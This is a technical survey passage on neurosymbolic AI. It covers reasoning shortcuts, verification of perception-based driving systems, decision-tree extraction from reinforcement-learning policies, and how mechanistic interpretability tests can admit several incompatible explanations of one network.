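### Shortcuts as symmetries

Takemura and colleagues look for shortcuts before training. They treat the training examples as constraints on how the network may assign labels to images, and count the assignments that satisfy them all. If only the intended assignment does, the task has no shortcuts.

In the five-digit example, both wrong readings use one label for two different digits, so requiring each digit to have its own label leaves only the correct reading. But this requirement isn't always enough. Take the digits 0 to 3, with the constraints that the labels for images of 0 and 3 add up to 3 and so do the labels for images of 1 and 2. Eight assignments that use each label once satisfy these constraints, because we can swap the labels within either pair and also swap the labels of one pair with those of the other.

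These cases share a symmetry, a rearrangement of the labels that leaves every constraint true. Testing swaps of each pair of labels can miss some symmetries, as Takemura and colleagues show with a counterexample. Three images have the intended labels 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each label to be one more than the label before it, counting round from 2 back to 0. Swapping any two labels breaks a constraint, but rotating all three keeps every constraint true, so 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 are also valid. Giving the model the true label of one image rules out these rotations.

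A complete check has to search for any other valid assignment. This search is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. But on eight benchmarks it took about half a second or less, with counting capped at 10,000. Takemura and colleagues also tried a simple repair that adds the true label for one network output at a time until no shortcut is left.

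| Benchmark | Network outputs | Shortcuts, labels may repeat | Shortcuts, each label used once | Labels added by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (the five digits) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
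| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

The repairs use the setting in which labels may repeat. On BDD-OIA, the repair fixed all 21 outputs, which amounts to labelling every concept. The counts for the driving and visual-logic tasks probably overstate the problem, because they come from only two to eight made-up examples per task, and a full training set could rule out more readings.

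### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious fix is to label the concepts. Concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020, are trained on labelled concepts and predict the answer only from the concepts they detect, so a person can correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes. This can require a lot of labelling. Takemura and colleagues' figure of 21 labels assumes that each output has one fixed meaning. A network that reads the whole scene could learn the right concepts for the labelled combinations and wrong ones for the rest, so ruling out every shortcut may require examples of every combination, about two million for 21 yes-or-no concepts. Pretrained vision-language models can label concepts more cheaply, but they make mistakes even on basic concepts, and networks trained on their labels can learn those mistakes.

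Prototypes need far fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia have the network turn each image into a point in space, and take the average point of the few labelled examples of a concept as its prototype. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable the concept:

P(concept c | image) = exp(−d_c²) / (sum of exp(−d²) over all the competing concepts),

where d is the distance to each prototype. With two competing concepts at squared distances of 1 and 3, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Training still uses the rules, but it now pulls each image mostly towards prototypes that are already near it, so an image that resembles the labelled 3 tends to end up as a 3. One labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96 per cent on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25 to 94 per cent on Kand-Logic. The theory behind the method assumes that images of the same concept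 form separate clusters. That is plausible for handwritten digits, but much less so for a street scene with a pedestrian, a red light and a dozen other things in it.

Training on several tasks at once can also rule out wrong readings. If the five-digit model has to give products as well as sums, the reading 3, 2, 3 turns 2 × 4 into 9 and the reading 4, 1, 2 turns 2 × 3 into 4, so both fail. The tasks must be chosen carefully. Marconato and colleagues discuss a model trained on the two examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and state that adding the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct reading. This is a slip, because reading every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 changes neither the sum nor the product. Adding a third task, which asks whether the first digit is larger, would leave only the correct reading. For the driving model, the natural second task is driving under the emergency rules, which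 treat pedestrians and red lights differently, but someone would have to collect those examples.

People can sometimes edit the rules instead. Adding the rule "a red light and a green light never appear together" stops a network from outputting "red light" for pedestrians, if the data include pedestrians at green lights. But people can't sensibly edit the rules of addition.

Reading each object separately requires no extra labels and can remove many shortcuts. For example, if the task is to tell whether two handwritten bits differ, a network that reads both at once has 15 shortcuts, while one that reads each bit separately has only one, which swaps 0 and 1. But a street scene must first be divided into objects, and the tools that do this make errors.

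If shortcuts remain, a model's confidence scores can at least show which concepts are in doubt. BEARS, a 2024 method, trains five to ten concept networks to fit the answers in different ways. One network might output "red light" for pedestrians and another "pedestrian" for red lights, while all of them agree on green lights. Averaging their outputs then gives high confidence for green lights and low confidence for the other two. The concepts are no more accurate than before, but users know which ones to distrust, and annotators can spend their time on those.

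A single network usually can't represent this doubt, because most of these systems treat concepts as independent. If there is a pedestrian and the network gives both "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5, the chance of neither is 0.25, so the probability of stopping is only 0.75. Training penalises this, which pushes the network towards certainty about at least one of the concepts, even if it is the wrong one. NeSyDM, a newer method, drops the independence assumption within a single model, and in experiments it matched or beat BEARS at detecting doubtful concepts.

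Of the ten remedies in the survey, Marconato and colleagues list four, including concept labels and prototypes, as having failed to remove all shortcuts on the driving benchmark, BDD-OIA. They list the other six as untested there. However, Andolfi and Giunchiglia report significant improvements on BDD-OIA from prototypes, so partial progress is possible.

### Proving things about "pedestrian"

Nobody can write a formal specification of which pixel patterns are pedestrians, so neurosymbolic verification uses a trained network as the definition. To prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, the verifier tries to show that the driving system stops the car for every input in which a pedestrian detector finds a pedestrian.

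The proof is then about the detector's output. It is easy to prove that the ambulance never proceeds when "pedestrian" is true, because the rules guarantee it for every image. But the network never outputs "pedestrian", so the guarantee never takes effect, and the ambulance drives at people even though the proof is correct. As Marra and colleagues put it, such guarantees cover the user's real requirement only if the symbols mean what the user intended.

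Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, prove a different property, robustness, which means that small changes to an image cannot change the outcome. Their driving system has two networks that take the same dashcam image. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules are that the car must brake for a red light or a car in front, and that it always does exactly one of the two actions. The system outputs the probability that the rules hold:

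p = P(brake) + P(accelerate) · (1 − P(red light)) · (1 − P(car in front)).

If the probabilities are 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, p is 0.724. An image counts as robust if p stays above 0.5 under every allowed change.

Both networks learned from labelled frames and reached accuracies of 97.2 and 96.3 per cent, so the system is much less prone to learning shortcuts than one trained only on final answers. But the property still depends on the concepts the detector reports. If the detector misses a red light on an empty road and the car accelerates through it, p is close to 1 and the rules count as satisfied.

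Computing the exact range of p is very hard. A verifier can first find a range for each concept's probability. Because p changes linearly with each probability when the others stay fixed, its lowest and highest values occur where every probability is at one end of its range. With n concepts, there are up to 2ⁿ such combinations to check, and each check requires a probability sum over all the concept combinations that satisfy the rules. Computing these sums is #P-hard, which is generally thought to be harder than finding a single solution. The full problem is NP^#P-hard, roughly a search in which every step can require solving a counting problem. Compiling the rules into a circuit beforehand means the hard counting is done only once, but each image still requires the search.

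Manginas and colleagues avoid the search by joining the networks and the circuit into one large graph and passing lower and upper limits through it, with the usual loss of precision. Suppose braking has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, a red light between 0.5 and 0.7, and a car in front between 0.7 and 0.9. The true minimum of p is 0.612. The computed lower limit is 0.606 if the probability of accelerating is treated as a separate quantity between 0.2 and 0.4, without requiring it to equal 1 minus the probability of braking. This loss is negligible, but such losses add up in larger circuits.

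They measured the loss on the addition of several handwritten digits, allowing each pixel value to change by 0.001. With two digits, their method and one that handles the logic exactly both proved robustness for 90.6 per cent of cases. With five digits, their method proved it for 76.7 per cent and the exact method for 78.3 per cent. With six, the exact method finished fewer than one in twenty cases within the 72-hour limit. Marabou, the exact verifier behind VeriX, needed 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone, without any logic.

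On the driving images, the logic is small and the networks are the bottleneck. The method took about 0.09 seconds per image, but the share of images it could prove robust fell quickly as the allowed change grew:

| Largest change to each pixel value | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004, so the proofs cover only changes smaller than the file can record. An unproved image may still be robust, because the bounds widen as they pass from 230,400 input values through six layers. Manginas and colleagues expect tighter bounds to help, and think that training the networks to be easy to verify would let the proofs cover substantially larger changes.

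## A game-playing network turned into a decision tree

When a network is too hard to verify directly, as on the driving images, researchers often work instead with a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that learns to imitate the network. People can read a small tree, and solvers can prove properties of quite large ones. About 29 per cent of the studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed extract symbolic knowledge from networks, and rule sets and trees are the most common form of explanation in the review. The claim is that the tree, or some other short program, describes what the network does.

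### How the tree learns

VIPER is an early method of this kind that later work still builds on. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, applied it to networks that had learned simple games by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score as feedback). Such a network is called a policy because it takes the current state of the game and picks a move. A decision tree also picks a move, but does so through a chain of questions. In Pong, one question might be whether the ball is below a certain height, and each answer leads to another question or to a move.

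A tree trained only to copy the moves in the network's recorded games plays badly, because its small mistakes lead to states that the network never reached and for which the tree has no examples. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, runs the network on every state that comes up, and records the network's move as the right answer. It then trains a new tree on all the examples so far and repeats. For Atari Pong, it ran 80 rounds of ten games and kept the best tree.

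Some mistakes matter much more than others. If the ball is at the far end of the screen, almost any move will do, but if it is about to pass the paddle, one wrong move loses the point. VIPER gives each state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected score after move a in state s if the network makes all the later moves, V(s) is the expected score if the network makes this move too, and the minimum is over the available moves. Suppose the three moves in Pong lead to expected scores of 4.0, 4.0 and 3.9 when the ball is far away, and 4.0, 3.0 and 3.0 when it is close. The weights are 0.1 and 1.0, so the second state appears ten times as often in the tree's training data.

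The weighting lets a small tree use its questions in the situations where the choice of move matters most. A tree of 769 nodes (384 questions and 385 moves) won every point in 50 test games of Atari Pong, as the network did. Without the weighting, the smallest tree to do so had 7,967 nodes.

### What the solver proved

Each path down a tree is a short list of inequalities, which is what a solver works with. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 paths, whereas 31 ReLU nodes can have about two billion combinations of modes.

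Bastani and colleagues used this most in a toy version of Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent and the player only has to keep the ball in play. They checked that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to go down and return. If it always returns, the same argument applies to every later bounce, and the player never loses. The game's physics and the tree are both linear within each region of states, so the property can be written as one long formula of linear inequalities. The solver Z3 searched for a starting state that violates the property.

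Z3 found that the tree could lose, even though it had a perfect score in 50 test games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues tried two separate repairs. One added a question at the top of the tree that picks a safer move in that region, and the other made the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses.

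| Controller | Nodes in tree | Average score (maximum) | What they proved | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (21) | at five states, how far the state can change before the move does | under 3 seconds per state |
| Toy Pong, after repair | 31 | 250 (250) | the player never loses | under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 (200) | the pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
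| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 | 200 (200) | small deviations die out | 3.9 seconds |

In the cart-pole task, the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The tree for the moving cart has one question and two possible pushes. The ten-step proof covers only a twentieth of a test run and replaces the true physics with a linear approximation. The tree in the last row didn't come from a network. Neither the original network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, so Bastani and colleagues trained a new tree to imitate a conventional controller. For Atari Pong, they could prove only facts about single states because they had no model of how the game moves. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates such stepwise guarantees from multi-step ones like the toy Pong proof.

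The tree was still faster to check. On a separate Pong network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

### If the network stays in use

The value of the toy Pong proof depends on whether the tree or the network plays the game. If the tree plays and the model of the game is correct, the proof covers the system. The network was used only to train the tree, so the network's own flaws don't affect the proof. The tree sometimes performs slightly worse than the network. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

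If the network goes on playing and the tree only describes it, the proof covers only the tree, and the network may act differently wherever the two disagree. In toy Pong, for example, the tree made an error that the network didn't. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't know whether the network has other errors of its own. They made the tree safer by adding a question to it, but that change had nothing to do with the network.

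Researchers usually measure the disagreement by sampling. They take states that they did not use for training and compute

fidelity = (number of states where tree and network pick the same move) / (number of states).

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this for a team of five simulated drones that search for targets on a grid. Their trees, with about 1,800 questions each, matched the networks on 97.9 per cent of 20,000 states. A probabilistic model checker, which computes how likely an event is in a system with random steps, then calculated a 0.3 per cent chance of collision, below the 1 per cent limit.

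To carry this over to the networks, they use a simple bound. If tree and network agree at every step, they behave identically, so the network can be worse only in runs with at least one disagreement. With H steps per run and a disagreement rate of ε, this gives

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H·ε.

With 200 steps and ε = 0.021, the added term is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, as Farooq and Iqbal say. At 99 per cent agreement, the term would still be 2. The total would stay under 1 per cent only if the tree differed from the network on at most one choice in about 29,000. Even a perfect match on all 20,000 states wouldn't establish such close agreement, because the true disagreement rate could still be about 0.015 per cent, which would add 3 percentage points over 200 steps.

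An example from Bastani and colleagues suggests that this calculation is not just pessimistic, and that 99 per cent agreement can be inadequate in practice. A player starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door near the left end leads to 300 points, and the right end is worth slightly less, say 299.5. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with the best policy on 99 of 100 moves but misses the door and scores nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees on 99 of 100 moves and scores 299.5.

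So it matters where the networks and the trees disagree. In the drone case, 68 per cent of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas and only 7 per cent close to another drone. Farooq and Iqbal also ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2 per cent. This is decent evidence that the networks are fairly safe when they start from the kind of positions tested, but it comes from simulation, and the proof about the trees adds little to it.

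Reporting agreement separately for each leaf of the tree helps somewhat. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that uses a constraint solver to answer users' questions about a tree. Suppose a tree's rule is that water is liquid if the room temperature plus a heater's contribution is between 0 and 100 degrees. For a room at −10 degrees, the solver calculates that the heater must add between 10 and 110 degrees for the water to be liquid. If the tree is a surrogate for another model, the tool also estimates how often the original model gives the same answer at each leaf, so a user can see which rules to distrust. State and colleagues say that the solver's answers apply to the original model only if this agreement is high.

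Large trees are also much less useful as explanations. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that although a computer can always list the rules behind a move in a VIPER tree, nobody can work through a deep tree by hand. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, shorten extracted trees one edit at a time, replaying the game after each edit and keeping the edit if the score hasn't dropped by more than a set margin. This protects the score, but as the corridor example shows, a policy can keep the score while matching almost none of the network's moves.

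### Reading the program out of the weights

A surrogate learns only from the network's outputs. The alternative is to translate the network's internal workings. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a method that does this automatically for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

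MIPS first looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly on test data, and simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. It then collects the hidden states from many runs. If the network has learned a discrete algorithm, these states fall into tight clusters, which MIPS tries to read as bits or whole numbers. For example, hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once every state has a label, MIPS lists which state follows which in a table and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces it.

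For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. With c and d as the next digits of the two numbers, the extracted program updates the bits like this:

- new a = 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1, otherwise 0
- new b = 1 if at least two of b, c and d are 1, otherwise 0

Here a is the output digit and b is the carry, so the network had learned the addition method taught in schools. Michaud and colleagues then proved by hand, in the verification language Dafny, that this program adds any binary numbers correctly.

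MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 that it failed. That comparison is now dated. MIPS sometimes failed because the clusters were too blurred, which made a few entries in the table wrong, so no simple formula fitted. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information in continuous values, so there were no clusters to label.

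The gap is smaller here than with a tree, because the program comes from the network's own states, but it remains. The Dafny proof is about the program, which uses exact bits, whereas the network has points scattered around a cluster centre. Michaud and colleagues tested whether this scatter ever pushes the network into the wrong cluster, but did not prove that it never does. Closing the gap entirely requires a proof about the weights themselves.

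### How far extraction reaches

These networks were tiny. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed a hidden state of one number, and the largest hidden state had 81. Work from 2026 has moved on to transformers, but still mostly on small, well-defined tasks.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, change the architecture to make programs easier to extract. Each part of their transformer either copies a number from another position or does a small calculation on two numbers. For the task of telling whether two successive bits differ, the extracted program simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is exactly right for bits. On 24 tasks that MIPS had also attempted, their programs were perfect on 20 and MIPS's on 21. Their method also handled five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't do. But it requires training a network with this special architecture, so it can't explain an existing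 one.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate ordinary small transformers into programs that behave identically, assuming that one rescaling step in the network is close to linear. The researchers then delete the parts of each program that make little difference to the output. A four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which the deletions cut to three lines that count the characters and output the most common one.

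The deletions reopen the gap between the program and the network. Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it matches the network on at least 90 per cent of sampled inputs. That is lower than the 97.9 per cent of the drone trees, although a match here requires the same prediction at every position in the string. By this standard they succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks where the network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, and for nine of 14 formal languages, such as strings of balanced brackets. They failed on every network that couldn't handle longer inputs. They take this to mean that such networks contain no short program, which is plausible only if the method rarely misses one. They concede that it can miss some, and they make no claim about whole language models.

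In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the game Breakout, with no training. Astra and another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then each translated the weights into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 states tested. But only 815 of the weights were non-zero, and they encoded a plan that Astra had designed beforehand, so the network was already a program before it was translated.

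Networks trained in the ordinary way were much harder to read. Given the weights of a network that plays Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes but missed how the player hits a mole, and mistook the hitting action for one to avoid. Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra mostly reads the first layer, which shows where things are on the board.

### Verifying most of the decisions

Instead of extracting a program from a finished network, a designer can build a system in which small, checkable parts make most of the decisions. Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, combine several small networks with a large one for yes-or-no decisions on tables of data:

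answer = max(small₁, …, smallₙ, large), with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

The system therefore answers yes whenever any small network does. If a proof shows that this small network ignores gender, the system would still answer yes if only the applicant's gender changed. For such proofs, Brassart and Simon compile the small network into a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that computes the same function. This leaves no surrogate gap as long as the system runs the version of the small network that they compiled, whose nodes output only 0 or 1.

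With one small network, the system had a proof for 75 per cent of its yes answers on Compas, a dataset about reoffending, and 94 per cent on Adult, a dataset about income. It can flag the remaining yes answers as unproven. Every no answer is also unproven, because a no requires the large network to agree.

The design loses some accuracy because the large network can't change a wrong yes to a no. On Adult, an ordinary network gave the answer no in 78 per cent of the cases where no was right, compared with 66 per cent for the combined system with three small networks. The combined system partly made up for this by finding more of the true yes cases.

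Compilation time also rises steeply with the number of inputs. For a network with ten hidden nodes, it took 3.5 seconds with 15 inputs, under two minutes with 20 and 45 minutes with 25. The Adult dataset has 113 inputs once every feature becomes a set of yes-or-no values, so the 94 per cent measures how often a small network decides, and a full proof for a network that reads all 113 could still be infeasible.

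## A small network that several algorithms explain equally well

An extracted program can give the same outputs as a network and still work differently inside. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to recover the algorithms that trained networks carry out, make the stronger claim that a network performs the steps of a specific algorithm in particular places. They test this by changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. This test is much stricter than comparing outputs, but several algorithms can still pass it on the same network.

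### Two algorithms for XOR

XOR is a function of two bits, a and b, that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it computes P = (a or b) and Q = (a and b), and outputs 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0. Another computes R = (a and not b) and S = (b and not a), and outputs 1 if either is 1. The two give the same output on all four inputs, so we can distinguish them only by their intermediate variables.

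A small network can also compute XOR. Its first layer has three nodes, its second has two, and an output of at least 0.5 counts as 1:

u = ReLU(a − b), v = ReLU(b − a), w = ReLU(a + b − 1)

p = ReLU(u + v + w), q = ReLU(w), y = p − q

| a, b | u, v, w | p, q | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

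To test whether the network uses "one or the other, but not both", a researcher matches P to the node p and Q to the node q, then picks two inputs, for example (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. In the algorithm, Q is 0 on the source. Putting that value into the run on the base gives P = 1 and Q = 0, so the answer becomes 1. In the network, q is also 0 on the source, and putting that value into the run on the base gives y = 1 − 0 = 1. This agreement is informative because both inputs give 0 when left alone. If the researcher had wrongly matched Q to p, the same swap would have given y = 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as 0, and the match would have failed because the algorithm gives 1.

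This operation is called an interchange intervention. The usual score is

interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps where the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps tested).

The network scores 100 per cent with P matched to p and Q to q. It also scores 100 per cent for the other algorithm, with R matched to u and S to v. The w in p and q cancels, so y always equals u + v, which is at least 1 exactly when R or S is 1.

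In this case, the two explanations are easy to reconcile because each algorithm describes only one layer. The first layer computes R, S and "both", and the second layer computes P and Q from them.

Researchers use the same operation, called activation patching, to look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components said to be responsible for a behaviour. They run a language model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the relevant information, then copy one component's value from one run to the other. The component is necessary if its corrupted value disrupts the behaviour in the normal run, and sufficient if its normal value restores the behaviour in the corrupted run. Some researchers insert zeros or average values instead, and Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, point out that the choice of inserted value can change which circuit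 they find.

### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a general theory of such tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

for every change i that the test allows. Here τ translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. So it makes no difference whether one changes the network and then translates, or translates and then changes the algorithm.

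Trained networks rarely set aside one node for one variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that determines whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match the variables for those two results to any groups of nodes in the trained network, but they succeeded after rotating the axes along which they read a layer. For example, if one node holds r + s and another holds r − s, neither holds r, but half their sum equals r. Distributed alignment search learns a suitable rotation and then swaps values along the new axes.

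Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The researcher replaces a network's internal values with values from inputs that differ only in ways the explanation treats as irrelevant, then checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. If the node u stands only for R, for example, its values on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) should be interchangeable, because R is 0 on all three. Redwood Research applied this method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether brackets are balanced.

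*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each of the two tests accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations, then counted how many passed. Their first example was an XOR network with two hidden layers of three nodes each.

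To find circuits, they took every possible subset of nodes and connections, deleted the rest of the network, and checked whether the subset still computed XOR without error. They found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every node as a logic gate that was consistent with the gates feeding into it. A node often has more than one possible reading. For example, a node that holds a + b takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs, so it is an "or" if the cut-off lies between 0 and 1, and an "and" if it lies between 1 and 2. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

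They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for nodes that match its variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. They tried only two XOR algorithms on this network and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement, because a working circuit with an added connection that makes no difference counts as another circuit. Méloux and colleagues also call two explanations incompatible whenever they differ in the algorithm or its location, which includes the two accounts of the network above, even though those can be reconciled. Still, none of the criteria they tested narrowed the candidates to one explanation, and neither did preferring the smallest circuit.

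As the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. The circuit search covered only the sparser circuits, so its counts are lower bounds. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

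It is less clear whether this matters for language models, and results from 2026 are mixed. Makou and colleagues studied a simple copying task in which the model sees A B C D … A B C and must output D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models in the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using tokens (the units of text a model reads) that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. They conclude that the circuits are interchangeable samples of one mechanism. Their method did detect a difference in small transformers that used separate components for two rules, which makes the negative result more convincing.

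*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of a group of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven defensible choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Such differences would be a serious problem for a company that has to file one explanation with a regulator.

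### Matching any network to any algorithm

Rotating the axes of a layer is one way to match an algorithm's variable to a network's internal values. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated methods, which can themselves do the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example based on the two pairs of objects. A circuit compares the first pair and then computes the final answer directly, so it never stores a result for the second pair. But anyone can recover that result by comparing the two values the circuit does store. If the first pair is "same" and the final answer is "not alike", the second pair must be "different". Whether this circuit carries out the three-step algorithm depends on whether such a calculation may be part of the match.

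Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task, provided the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. If every input leaves a distinct pattern in a hidden layer, a complex enough map can identify the input from the pattern, compute whatever variable the algorithm calls for, and, after the swap, choose a hidden state that leads to the right output. The network is then used mainly to store the input.

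The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that no two inputs share a hidden state. In each layer, every possible output must be reachable from some hidden state, and the network must have enough nodes, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions roughly hold for real models, though they concede exceptions.

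Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem, to networks that could not do the task. The task was to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names appear. The researchers trained small invertible networks as maps to match this variable to the middle layer of Pythia models. On untrained models with random weights, the maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. The maps could also match the algorithm to two small trained models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, that never learned the task.

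A perfect score for an untrained model is evidence mostly about the map. The failure resembles a reasoning shortcut, because in both a variable doesn't mean what its label suggests.

### Limiting the match

The most common reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the experiments on names, rotations scored close to 100 per cent only on the fully trained model, and their scores over training roughly followed the model's ability. But Sutter and colleagues could not derive a principled reason to prefer rotations from this, and a network may store some variables in a more complicated way.

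Even simple maps can go wrong, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a thought experiment. A language model chooses between "is" and "are" from a number n, using "are" when n is positive. An added node g is −1 for male subjects and +1 for female ones, but nothing in the model reads it. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so suppose the pair (g, n) is (−1, −0.5) for the man and (1, −0.5) for the woman. The two subjects differ by √2 along the diagonal direction that mixes g and n equally. Replacing the man's value along that direction with the woman's therefore adds 1 to both g and n, which gives (0, 0.5). The model switches from "is" to "are", which wrongly suggests that gender controls the verb.

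They call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that linear maps can always link two such directions if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

A more worrying case is Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. A plausible hypothesis is that it keeps a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the absent carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues could not find such a variable using rotations, but they did using maps that were only slightly more flexible. When they removed the two dimensions they had found this way, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They take this as strong evidence that the model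 doesn't use those dimensions to add, though they note that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Researchers had already debated a version of this problem. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching along a learned direction can activate a normally dormant pathway and create an "interpretability illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that their definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. That objection is harder to apply to parasite features, because the steering direction can be one that the model normally uses and the two directions can concern unrelated things.

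Another reply is to require that the match work on new inputs, which does catch the worst cases. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their complicated maps on names that were not in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that prediction and generalisation are the best way to study which matches to admit. But the parasite features worked on test sentences and sums held back from training, so testing on new inputs of the same type is not enough.

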